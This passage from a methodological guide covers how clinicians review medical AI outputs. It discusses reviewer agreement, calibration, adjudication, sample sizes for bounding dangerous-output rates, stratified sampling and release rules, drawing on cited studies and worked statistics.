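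In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and collected new replies from four models. Two independent clinicians judged whether 50 of the replies dealt appropriately with the missing information. One approved 52% and the other 70%. On the 28 replies where the deletion had removed relevant clinical facts, the figures were 46% and 68%. The clinicians differed in how much caution they expected, but neither judged replies to the complete messages, so it is unclear whether the deletions caused the disagreement. Many of the shortened messages also broke off in the middle of a word, which may have made it unusually easy to notice that information was missing.

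A better experiment would have the same clinicians score the same outputs twice, some weeks apart, then repeat this with the missing facts added. Missing information explains any disagreement that disappears once the facts are added. If clinicians whose own scores are stable still disagree, the most likely explanation is that their values differ.

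## What makes reviewers agree more?

It is easier for a team to change how much text its reviewers score at a time, and how they prepare, than to change what they value. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the amount of text by having six physicians score the same answers both whole and sentence by sentence.

The test used 100 questions from real patients of K Health, an online clinic. Each question had three answers, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and three of the six physicians scored each of the 300 answers. They used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed that an answer was correct, that it addressed the question and that it communicated risks. In the sentence version, they rated one highlighted sentence at a time, for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

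The table gives Randolph's kappa for each method. The last column is for whole-answer ratings derived from the sentence scores. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as disclosing risk if any sentence mentioned a risk.

| Dimension | Whole answer | Each sentence | Verdict from sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
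| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Disclosure of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

For correctness, the rise from 0.74 to 0.90 means two physicians gave matching scores about 93% of the time instead of 83%. For relevance, the share of matching scores fell from 81% to 55%.

### Why sentences suit facts better than omissions

One patient asked whether Accutane, an acne drug, is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she got pregnant. A physician can check the statement "Accutane is not an antibiotic" without reading the rest of the answer. A whole answer is harder to score because it may contain five true statements and a doubtful one, and physicians can disagree about how much the doubtful one should count.

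A sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. GPT-4's reply explained that the drug reduces oil in the skin, which helps show why it isn't an antibiotic but has nothing to do with pregnancy. Physicians could therefore disagree about whether that sentence is relevant or padding. Someone scoring the whole answer can see that it addresses both questions and doesn't have to decide whether each sentence is relevant. One physician wrote afterwards that "you need to put the highlighted text in context as well".

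Reviewers who score individual sentences have nothing to score when a reply leaves something out. A reply about Accutane could omit the severe birth defects the drug can cause, and every sentence in it could still be true. It could even pass on risk disclosure, in the last column, if one sentence listed dry lips as a side effect.

The physicians were also inconsistent in their own scores for risk. When they rescored six answers at the end of the study, their whole-answer scores matched their original scores 97% of the time for correctness but only 47% of the time for risk. Six answers is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the physicians had no settled view of how much disclosure is enough.

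Bologna and colleagues suggest a checklist of risks but haven't tested it. A checklist replaces "is anything missing?" with questions about particular facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this approach with language models that compare clinical notes with consultation transcripts. When the models just looked for problems, they did little better than chance at telling notes with an omission from complete ones. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, although the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. People may gain less from a checklist than the models did, because physicians in a study cited by Fox and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors.

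Some evidence suggests that checklists for particular cases also give more reproducible scores. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compares primary care physicians with two AI systems in ten scenarios, each played by two patient actors. On checklist items such as history taking and warning signs, the ranking of the physicians and the two systems was fairly consistent from one actor to the other. It was much less consistent on some general ratings, such as how clearly they explained information. But someone has to write a checklist for every case, and a checklist won't help reviewers notice a risk its writer forgot.

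### How much of the gain is real?

The high agreement on correctness may mostly reflect how few errors the physicians found. With sentence scoring, the average correctness scores were 0.98 out of 1 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians' answers. If those averages are roughly the share of answers that passed, two reviewers who failed answers at random at the same rates would agree on about 94% of them, giving a Randolph's kappa of 0.87. The kappa for the verdicts was 0.88. This check is rough because the paper doesn't explain how it scaled the averages. Others could use the team's released ratings for a better check by counting how often two physicians marked the same sentence wrong.

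The physicians' answers scored only 0.78 for correctness when reviewers scored each answer as a whole. They were also the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues think reviewers may have mistaken length for accuracy. If so, scoring each sentence separately is fairer. But a short answer made up of true sentences can still mislead a patient by what it leaves out, and in that case the whole-answer score of 0.78 is more useful. Sentence scoring can also miss contradictions between sentences.

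The kappas in the table also call for caution because they all come from merged scores. Before calculating agreement, the team combined "agree" with "partially agree" and "disagree" with "partially disagree", because it found that the finer distinctions added variability but no value. Merging can change kappa a lot. Suppose two physicians score 100 answers and match exactly on 50, split between "agree" and "partially agree" on 35, and disagree more seriously on 15. Merging raises their raw agreement from 50% to 85%.

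κ on five points = (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.38

κ on three points = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

Merging "agree" and "partially agree" into one category can double kappa without either physician changing a score. Merging makes sense if the team would treat the two ratings the same way when deciding on release. But a physician who only partially agrees that an answer is correct may have noticed that one dose in it is wrong. Teams should choose the categories before they see the scores, and also report agreement on the original scale.

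### The cost of reading every sentence

Scoring a whole answer took 239 seconds on average, and scoring its sentences took 460. At the $25 an hour that Bologna and colleagues paid, having three physicians score all 300 answers would cost about $1,500 for whole answers and $2,900 for sentences. Many hospitals would pay physicians far more than $25 an hour.

Scoring three sentences instead of six would roughly halve the time, and the ratings based on three had a correlation above 0.8 with those based on six. But the three sentences are among the six, so the two averages would have a correlation of about 0.71 even if the scores of sentences in the same answer were unrelated.

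Reviewing three sentences per answer may be enough to compare two tools on correctness, but sampling is a poor way to find a dangerous statement. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a random sample of three sentences will include it 37.5% of the time, and a sample of six 75%.

### Practice before scoring

In calibration, reviewers score practice outputs, compare their scores and agree on how to read the rubric before the real scoring starts. Many teams also write worked anchors, which are example outputs that each come with the right score and the reason for it. The SAFE-Triage form allows a mild error at a triage score of 5, so an anchor for that score could be a reply that tells a patient to see a doctor tomorrow about a sprain that only needs rest.

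Deciding in advance which practice disagreements to discuss helps reviewers agree. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, five health professionals discussed any practice answer that some had rated safe and others unsafe, or whose accuracy or empathy scores differed by two or more points. The team left the practice scores out of the final analysis. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of high-risk mental health conversations, each clinician scored five practice transcripts and received individual feedback, including the reasons for the expected scores.

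Practice rounds can also reveal ambiguous rubric items. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) ran two small ones before their main test of replies to prostate cancer patients. One reply recommended AZO, a drug for urinary pain. A clinician commented that this wasn't necessarily incorrect, but she would generally recommend Flomax. The clinicians weren't sure whether "correctness" meant factual accuracy or good clinical judgement, so they kept revising the rubric.

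Agreement on correctness improved over the three rounds. The ICC was 0.50 in the first round and 0.69 in the second, and alpha was 0.81 in the final round of 314 replies. The clearer rubric probably helped, but the team also hid each reply's author from the clinicians after the first round, and a third clinician joined for the last. The clinicians also scored a different set of replies in each round, and alpha and the ICC aren't directly comparable.

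The gain from practice was smaller in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), which scored language models' replies to counselling prompts. Reviewers' average agreement with expert reference scores rose 4.6 percentage points between two rounds, to 78.8%, excluding one of the seven reviewers, whom the team dropped. Calibration and training took 55 of the project's 218 hours of human work and $4,000 of the $10,528 that work cost.

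Reviewers who agree in practice rounds may not agree as well in the real scoring. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave eight clinicians three practice rounds for Amazon's test of health assistants. The clinicians scored too generously at first and then overcorrected, so the team gave them guides with concrete examples. Only two major disagreements remained in the last practice round. But in the real scoring, which used a five-point scale, clinicians' scores were within one point of each other only 70% of the time for triage and 63% for helpfulness. Random scoring would produce that level of agreement 52% of the time.

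Vatanparvar and colleagues also compared the clinicians' practice scores with those of a panel of language models, and later used the clinicians to validate the same panel. If the clinicians had learned to score more like the models, the models would look more accurate than they were.

Calibration does not guarantee that reviewers will agree. Even after practising together, the experts in the postpartum study by Zhao and colleagues agreed poorly on safety or harm, as did the three psychiatrists who judged replies by such different standards.

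### Three professions and one chatbot

Reviewers may also disagree because they have different ideas of what a tool is for. In *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health Chatbot*, Maw, Lupi and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that asks emergency department patients about needs such as housing, food and transport. A social worker played the patient in 27 synthetic scenarios. The social worker, a nurse practitioner and a physician then independently marked each conversation on ten yes/no criteria.

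On seven criteria, each reviewer passed at least 85% of the conversations. The table shows the other three criteria and the changes the team planned after discussing them.

| Criterion | Nurse practitioner passed | Social worker passed | Physician passed | Planned change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored the relevant social needs | 41% | 37% | 74% | The chatbot will ask about other needs before it ends the conversation |
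| Collected enough information to plan care | 44% | 44% | 89% | The chatbot will ask about other concerns and say that the care team will get the information, while clinicians will gather the details |
| Responded properly to safety concerns | 56% | 59% | 93% | The team will rename the criterion, and the chatbot will tell patients with a new medical problem to press their call light, then stop |

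The 0.69 that the paper reports as "agreement" on safety is the average share of conversations that the reviewers passed. The kappa of −0.04 implies that two reviewers gave the same mark about 56% of the time, slightly less often than expected by chance.

The discussion showed that reviewers expected the chatbot to ask more questions in an emergency, such as how severe a patient's breathing trouble was, while its designers had told it to stop and alert staff. The team therefore decided to rename "safety and harm prevention" as "recognition of human physical and mental health emergencies", which tells reviewers more clearly what to look for.

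Maw and colleagues report only one round of scoring, so the study doesn't show whether these changes improve agreement. If the next round uses both a new chatbot and a new rubric, it will be hard to tell which one affected agreement. Having the reviewers rescore the original 27 conversations with the new rubric would separate the two effects.

Clearer wording would not fix every low score. The social worker noted that the chatbot had missed hints of violence, which is a failure whether its job is to interview patients or only to screen them. The social worker knew what to listen for, having helped write the scenarios, but the nurse practitioner gave similar marks. Leaving detailed questions to clinicians may be right, but it could also turn a fail into a pass without the chatbot collecting any more information.

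### Settling the disagreements that remain

The best argument for adjudication is that some disagreements come from simple mistakes. A reviewer may have missed a line about the patient's medication, and a colleague can point it out. A team that discusses these cases also learns which parts of its rubric to rewrite.

Adjudication takes more clinical time, often from senior people. In the final round of the prostate cancer study, Hao and colleagues sent 41 of the 314 replies (13%) to a fourth clinician and two to a fifth. Many teams save time by adjudicating only large gaps between scores, such as the three-point gap in the SAFE-Triage study. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two reviewers gave different scores to 125 of 360 responses, but a third reviewer settled only the 18 with the largest gaps because the team had chosen to adjudicate the top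 5%. The team averaged the other scores, whatever the disagreement was about.

The main argument against adjudication is that the third reviewer may also be wrong. If each reviewer independently has a 70% chance of noticing a dangerous fault, two reviewers will both notice it 49% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. If a third reviewer settles the disagreements, the panel catches the fault 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 78% of the time. If the team instead withholds any output that either of the first two reviewers flags, it catches the fault 91% of the time but also withholds more safe outputs. Discussion could do worse than either method if a junior reviewer who is right defers to a senior one.

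A consensus score also hides how much reviewers disagreed, and it doesn't show who was right. In Bentley and colleagues' study of suicide-risk conversations, the three clinicians were unanimous on 336 of the 450 consensus ratings and split two to one on 113. They gave three different answers on the last one, so the team used the psychologist's rating.

In the individual scores, the psychologist was outvoted in only 7 of the 113 splits, compared with about 38 expected if all three clinicians were equally likely to dissent. A team could use a pattern like this to find out who needs more training, or whether the professions read the form differently.

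Reviewers' original scores are easily lost when only their consensus is published. *Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework Vs a Standard Large Language Model* tested dietary advice for people with recurrent kidney stones. For one of its experiments, the published workbook contains only the reviewers' final consensus on safety, which was that 25 of the standard model's 30 recommendations were safe. Readers can't tell whether any reviewer had doubts about those 25. The *K-Bench* database avoids this problem by keeping every individual response, the rubric version, and a history of consensus decisions that people can add to but not overwrite.

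### Agreement on easier questions

The simplest way to raise agreement is to remove difficult questions from the review form. In Heerschap and colleagues' study, two critical care clinicians scored the outputs of the rule-augmented tool. Before adjudication, they gave exactly the same score to 90% of outputs for jargon and 75% for clarity, but only 37.5% for triage advice and 25% for diagnosis. Across the whole form, their scores matched 48.7% of the time. Scoring only jargon and clarity would have raised agreement to 82.5%, but the form would no longer have measured whether the tool sent patients to the right place.

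Researchers sometimes have good reasons to drop a question that reviewers find hard to answer. Hao and colleagues replaced "trustworthiness" with "empathy" because the clinicians found it difficult to judge trust from a patient's point of view. The change was reasonable for a panel of clinicians, but it meant the study could not show whether patients would trust a wrong reply.

Yes/no questions can make agreement look better than it is. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), pairs of reviewers agreed 83% to 100% of the time on whether follow-up was appropriate, yet the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was only 0.33. The median ICC was 0.19 for the seven yes/no safety items and 0.45 for the 14 scaled items, partly because reviewers answered "yes" to several safety items for almost every consultation.

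A team can test a new rubric by including outputs with known faults, such as a missing warning, and counting how many faults reviewers catch with the old rubric and with the new one. If agreement rises but reviewers catch no more faults, the new rubric has probably just made scoring easier.

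## How many outputs and how many reviewers are enough?

If 1% of a triage chatbot's outputs are dangerous, a random sample of 100 will still contain no dangerous outputs 37% of the time. So reviewers who find nothing dangerous in such a sample haven't proved that the chatbot is safe, though they can estimate an upper limit on how common dangerous outputs are.

To find the limit, call the true rate p. Each output is safe with probability 1 − p, so n independent outputs are all safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The limit is the rate at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

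(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small early trials of new treatments, and warn doctors not to call a treatment harmless because a few patients had no side effects. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

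| Outputs read, none dangerous | Exact limit | 3/n | Dangerous outputs per 10,000 at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 722 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 30 |

A system that gave no dangerous advice on 40 vignettes, the number in the SAFE-Triage study, could still give dangerous advice to one patient in 14 (about 7%). With no dangerous advice in the 250 or 1,000 cases in Utah's rules for staged release (covered in a later section), the upper limit would be 1.2% or 0.3%, respectively.

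A team can also rearrange the formula as n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) to plan its sample size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean outputs and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

A plan that allows no dangerous outputs often rejects tools that meet the limit. A tool with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of producing at least one dangerous output among 299. A team that allows one dangerous output needs to review 473 outputs to support the same 1% limit. The team should choose between these plans in advance, because reviewing more outputs only after a failure makes the evidence for the limit look stronger than it is.

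The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every dangerous output. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers notice 70% of dangerous outputs, finding none among 300 outputs gives a limit of 1.4% instead of 1%.

When reviewers find at least one dangerous output, the team needs a two-sided confidence interval for the rate of dangerous outputs. The standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses as its starting point. The lower end is the rate at which reviewers would find this many dangerous outputs or more 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which they would find this many or fewer 2.5% of the time.

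In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, human reviewers found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6% with an interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. For Anthropic's Claude alone, they found 3 failures in 90 cases, a similar rate (3.3%) but with a wider interval of 0.7% to 9.4%. A hospital with a 5% limit couldn't tell from either result whether the true failure rate was within it.

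### Why random samples contain too few emergencies

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users have an emergency. A random sample of 1,000 outputs will include about 20 of them. If reviewers find no missed emergencies, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of missed emergencies is 0.3% among all users, but 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, among people with an emergency. A chatbot that told one in seven emergency patients to stay at home would give dangerous advice to less than 0.3% of its users. Collecting 300 emergencies by random sampling would take about 15,000 outputs.

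A large sample can include few of the most urgent cases. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, a study of emergency triage for children, used 14,832 test cases, but only 251 were at the most urgent of five levels. The model placed 4 of these at one of the two least urgent levels (1.6%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 4.0%). It made the same error with 93 of the 1,418 children at the second level. These 97 errors are only 0.65% of all test cases but 5.8% of those at the two most urgent levels.

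The usual solution is stratified sampling, in which a team divides cases into groups and takes a set number from each. The respiratory study *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used 50 low-risk, 50 moderate-risk and 50 high-risk questions. The researchers chose 150 so that an acceptability rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points, but they acknowledge that this is too few to assess rare safety errors. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of the 50 high-risk questions, a rate of 8% with a confidence interval of 2% to 19%.

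A stratified sample has too many emergencies to represent ordinary users, so its raw error rate needs reweighting:

overall rate = sum of (each group's share of real users × its error rate)

ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8% of the high-risk questions and 3% of the others. The raw overall rate of 4.7% would apply if a third of users had an emergency. If only 2% did, and the rest were split evenly between low and moderate risk, the overall rate would be 0.02 × 8% + 0.98 × 3% = 3.1%. The team should still report the 8% separately, because emergencies barely affect the reweighted total.

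The same idea works for a tool already in use. Each reviewed output represents a number of outputs equal to 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a service has 10,000 outputs, of which 200 went to people with emergencies. Reviewers read all 200, plus a random 200 of the other 9,800, and find 6 dangerous outputs in the first group and 1 in the second. The one in the second group represents 49 outputs, so the estimated total is 6 + 49 = 55, or 0.55%. Because a single reviewed output contributes 49 of those 55, the estimate is very uncertain, and the upper end of the interval for the second group alone is about 270 dangerous outputs.

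If the team sorts a live service's outputs by the tool's own urgency levels, the emergencies the tool missed will be in the non-urgent group. The team needs to sort by something else, such as the patient's symptoms or a nurse's later assessment, and it should sample the tool's "stay at home" advice heavily.

The number of outputs also matters within each complaint and patient group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule of three applies within age and sex groups. If reviewers find no errors in 300 outputs, but only 30 of those concern children, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1% overall and 9.5% for children.

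Five urgency levels and nine complaints already make 45 combinations, so 300 cases for each would require 13,500 cases. Fewer are needed if each case can count towards several groups. For example, a vignette about an older woman's heart attack can count towards emergencies, chest pain and older patients. This gives a useful limit for each group, but it could still miss a fault that affects only one combination, such as heart attacks in young women.

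### Repeated runs are not new patients

A team could reach 800 outputs by running 40 vignettes 20 times each. But outputs from the same vignette tend to resemble one another, so the later runs add less information than new vignettes would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

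design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of outputs per case and r is the correlation between outputs from the same case. Dividing the total number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would be about as informative.

| Sample | m | r | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs from 100 cases | 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 |
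| 1,000 outputs from 40 cases | 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 294 |
| 800 outputs from 40 cases | 20 | 0.9 | 18.1 | 44 |

A low r is appropriate for loosely related outputs, such as answers to different cases written from one template. Exact repeats can have an r close to 1. In the SAFE-Triage study, the prompted tool gave the meningitis vignette the same urgency level in all 20 runs, so the last 19 added no information about how it would triage other patients. The 64 emergency responses in the ChatGPT Health test came from four vignettes. If r were 0.5, they would be equivalent to fewer than eight independent responses.

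Treating related questions as independent can make results look far more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reanalysed two popular tests of language models and found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error, a measure of how much an average would vary from sample to sample. When the standard error triples, the sample gives only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions.

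The design effect is an approximation, and Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for dangerous outputs. A simple alternative is to mark a case as failed if any of its runs is dangerous, then apply the formula to the number of cases. If 40 cases produce no dangerous outputs in 20 runs each, the limit is still about 7%, but it now applies to the share of cases that would fail at least once in 20 runs.

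The unit counted also has to match the claim. Kaur discusses a safety test in which Anthropic took five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. The interval for the rate of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the rate for responses because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

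Repeats are still the best way to find intermittent faults. If a tool gives dangerous advice in 10% of runs on a particular case, one run has a 10% chance of showing it and 20 runs have an 88% chance. The respiratory study asked each question twice, but used only the first answers to compare the models and the second to check consistency. More consistent answers aren't necessarily safer. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, made a model's answers more repeatable by reducing the randomness in how it chose words, but the model still undertriaged patients with warning signs.

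When the number of outputs is fixed, using new cases is usually better than repeating the same ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of model calls on a multiple-choice exam. Using the calls for new questions and different prompt wordings, instead of asking each question three times, roughly halved the error.

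### How many reviewers does each output need?

Averaging several reviewers' scores makes them more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the improvement from the ICC of a single reviewer:

ICC of the average of k reviewers = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

If a single reviewer's ICC is 0.3, the average rating of three reviewers has an ICC of 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56. With nine reviewers it is just under 0.8, and with ten it is 0.81.

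| Single-reviewer ICC | Two reviewers | Three | Five | Ten | Needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 2 |

Improving the rubric is often cheaper than hiring more reviewers. If a clearer form raises the single-reviewer ICC from 0.3 to 0.5, the team needs four reviewers instead of ten. For the psychiatrists' scores on boundaries, where the ICC was 0.087, the formula gives 42 reviewers, which is impractical.

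The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent and tend to cancel out, but a bias that all reviewers share remains after averaging. Suppose an output deserves a 3, each reviewer is typically off by a point at random, and all of them are also half a point too generous because they trust fluent writing. Averaging ten reviewers' scores cuts the random error from 1 point to about 0.3, but the average is still about 3.5. The ICC doesn't detect this bias, because it raises every score equally. Similarly, if nobody on a panel knows that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, ten reviewers will fail to notice that the output lacks a warning, just as one would. Adding a reviewer from another specialty would help more than adding an eleventh from the same one.

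### More cases or more reviewers per case?

Suppose a team can pay for 300 scores, and scores have a standard deviation of one point. Real differences between outputs (O) account for 30% of the variance, differences in reviewers' strictness (R) for 10%, and other disagreement (E) for 60%, which gives a single-reviewer ICC of 0.3. If k reviewers each score the same n outputs, the variance of the tool's average score is O/n + R/k + E/(nk). The table compares four ways to spend the budget.

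| Design | Standard error of the average score | Limit if no output is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer scores 300 outputs | 0.32 | 1.0% |
| Three reviewers all score the same 100 | 0.20 | 3.0% |
| Ten reviewers all score the same 30 | 0.15 | 9.5% |
| Ten reviewers score 30 different outputs each | 0.11 | 1.0% |

The last design is the best on both measures. It divides the outputs among ten reviewers, so one unusually strict or lenient reviewer has less effect on the result, and no output is read twice. Reading each output three times catches more faults, but not enough to make up for the smaller sample. If each reviewer independently notices 70% of dangerous outputs, the limit is 1.4% for 300 outputs read once and about 3.0% for 100 read three times.

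In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated studies of machine translation using nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. Similarly, they found that for the same number of ratings, scoring more documents once gave more repeatable rankings of the translation systems than scoring half as many twice. They caution that the better choice depends on whether documents or raters vary more.

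Other research, however, supports using more raters per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough to compare models reliably, but almost always with more than ten raters per item. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), one measure required at least 25 raters per item even with 1,000 items, although more items worked better on another measure.

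Much of this conflict arises because the studies had different aims. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by average quality. The other two studies examined how closely a model's answers match a whole population's opinions, often on subjective matters such as whether a comment is toxic. Three raters can't show whether people split 60–40 or 90–10. A team needs more cases if it wants to know how often its chatbot endangers patients, and more psychiatrists if it wants to know how they would divide over a reply about self-harm.

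Each reviewer usually scores many outputs, and ignoring this underestimates the number of ratings needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons using social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation treated the raters of each comment as separate people, but 2,500 when it kept track of who had rated each batch.

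A team can't measure disagreement if only one reviewer reads each output, so some teams have every reviewer read a shared subset and assign fewer reviewers to the rest. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, at least two clinicians read each of 250 scan summaries written for patients, and all six read 50 of them. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had all ten raters score 200 questions. Two raters scored each of the remaining questions, and another physician stepped in when they couldn't agree. The shared outputs show which reviewers are strict and how far reviewers differ, while the others let the team cover a wider range of outputs.

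A language model's scores can sometimes reduce the number of human reviews needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a method in which a model scores every output and people score a random sample to correct the model's errors. The reduction depends on R², the square of the correlation between the model's scores and the reviewers'. If a team needs the precision of 200 human reviews and R² is 0.7, it needs only 65 human reviews if the model scores 2,000 outputs. Having the model score more outputs can't reduce the number of human reviews below 200 × (1 − R²), or 60.

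An R² of 0.7 requires a correlation of 0.84. The model judge in the SAFE-Triage study had an average correlation of at most 0.19, so using it would still require at least 193 of 200 human reviews. The formula also applies only to averages, so it doesn't show that 65 human reviews are enough to find rare dangerous outputs.

### Comparing versions and estimating kappa

If an update to a tool cuts problematic answers from 20% to 10%, a team that reviews about 200 outputs from each version has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a change in rarer errors takes far more outputs. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 4,670 per version to detect a fall in dangerous outputs from 1% to 0.5%. In *PresenceBench*, models had 6 safety failures in 72 cases with one set of instructions and 1 in 72 with another, a sixfold difference that could still have been due to chance (p = 0.116).

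*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing both versions on the same cases. For yes/no results, McNemar's test then uses only the cases on which the versions differ.

| | New version acceptable | New version problematic |
|---|---|---|
| Old version acceptable | 150 | 8 |
| Old version problematic | 22 | 20 |

The rate of problematic answers falls from 21% to 14%. An exact McNemar's test compares the 22 answers that improved with the 8 that got worse and gives p = 0.016. If the same rates had come from two separate sets of 200 cases, p would be about 0.065. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, the team needs about 240 shared cases, or about 460 separate cases per version. Riley and colleagues also recommend giving both systems' outputs for a case to the same reviewer, so that a strict reviewer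 affects both equally.

Estimating kappa precisely can require a large sample when unsafe outputs are rare. In the earlier example, the mostly safe set would need nearly 1,400 outputs to narrow the interval for kappa to about 0.1 on either side, while the evenly split set reached the same precision with 100. Deliberately adding unsafe outputs therefore reduces the number of outputs needed, but the resulting kappa describes the enriched sample and will usually be higher than in routine use.

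Choosing a sample size also requires estimating how much agreement to expect. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* based its sample size on an expected kappa of 0.8. The physicians in HealthBench reached only about 0.36, so a team reviewing patient-facing advice should run a pilot before assuming a kappa as high as 0.8.

### What published guidance recommends

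Published guidance rarely connects the number of outputs reviewed to the rate of dangerous outputs a team will accept. Tam and colleagues recommend reviewing 130 outputs for clinical uses and 100 for patient education. If reviewers found nothing dangerous, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous outputs would be 2.3% for clinical uses and 3.0% for patient education. A 3.0% limit may be acceptable for a leaflet on healthy eating, but at 2.3%, a triage tool with 10,000 users could give dangerous advice to 230 of them.

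McKinney and colleagues recommend calculating the number in advance instead of using a fixed one, and note that acceptable thresholds for many measures are still unsettled. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, requires at least two independent experts per review and a statistical justification for the number of experts. Kim finds no widely adopted method for deciding how many outputs people should read.

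A power calculation can also give a sample size that is too small to show that dangerous advice is rare. *Comparative performance of four large language models in generating evidence-based exercise prescriptions* calculated that 24 patient profiles were enough to detect a moderate difference between the models' average scores, and used 30. Thirty is reasonable for comparing averages, but even if none of 30 outputs contained dangerous advice, the upper limit on the rate of such advice would be 9.5%.

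Including many emergency cases in the sample need not take an impractical amount of reviewers' time. If two clinicians each read 300 emergency cases and 300 others, and spent the 239 seconds per case that physicians took to score a whole answer in the K Health study, the review would take about 80 hours in total, though long triage conversations would take more. Writing 300 emergency cases that really differ from one another, and agreeing on the right answer to each, could well be harder.

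## How do scores become a decision to release?

The team needs a release rule to turn reviewers' scores on a sample into a decision to show or withhold something. Some rules determine whether one output reaches a patient, and others determine whether a whole tool goes into use. The team should choose the rule before it sees the scores, because afterwards it can usually find one that its tool passes.

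Suppose reviewers score ten outputs from each of three tools, from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (fully appropriate). One reviewer then rereads each set of ten and says whether they would release the tool. The table applies four common kinds of rule to these scores.

| Tool | Scores | Average of at least 4.0 | At least 90% score 4 or 5 | No score of 1 | Reviewer's overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
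| A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | Release (4.6) | Release (90%) | Block | Block |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | Block (3.9) | Release (90%) | Release | Release |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | Release (4.4) | Block (70%) | Release | Block |

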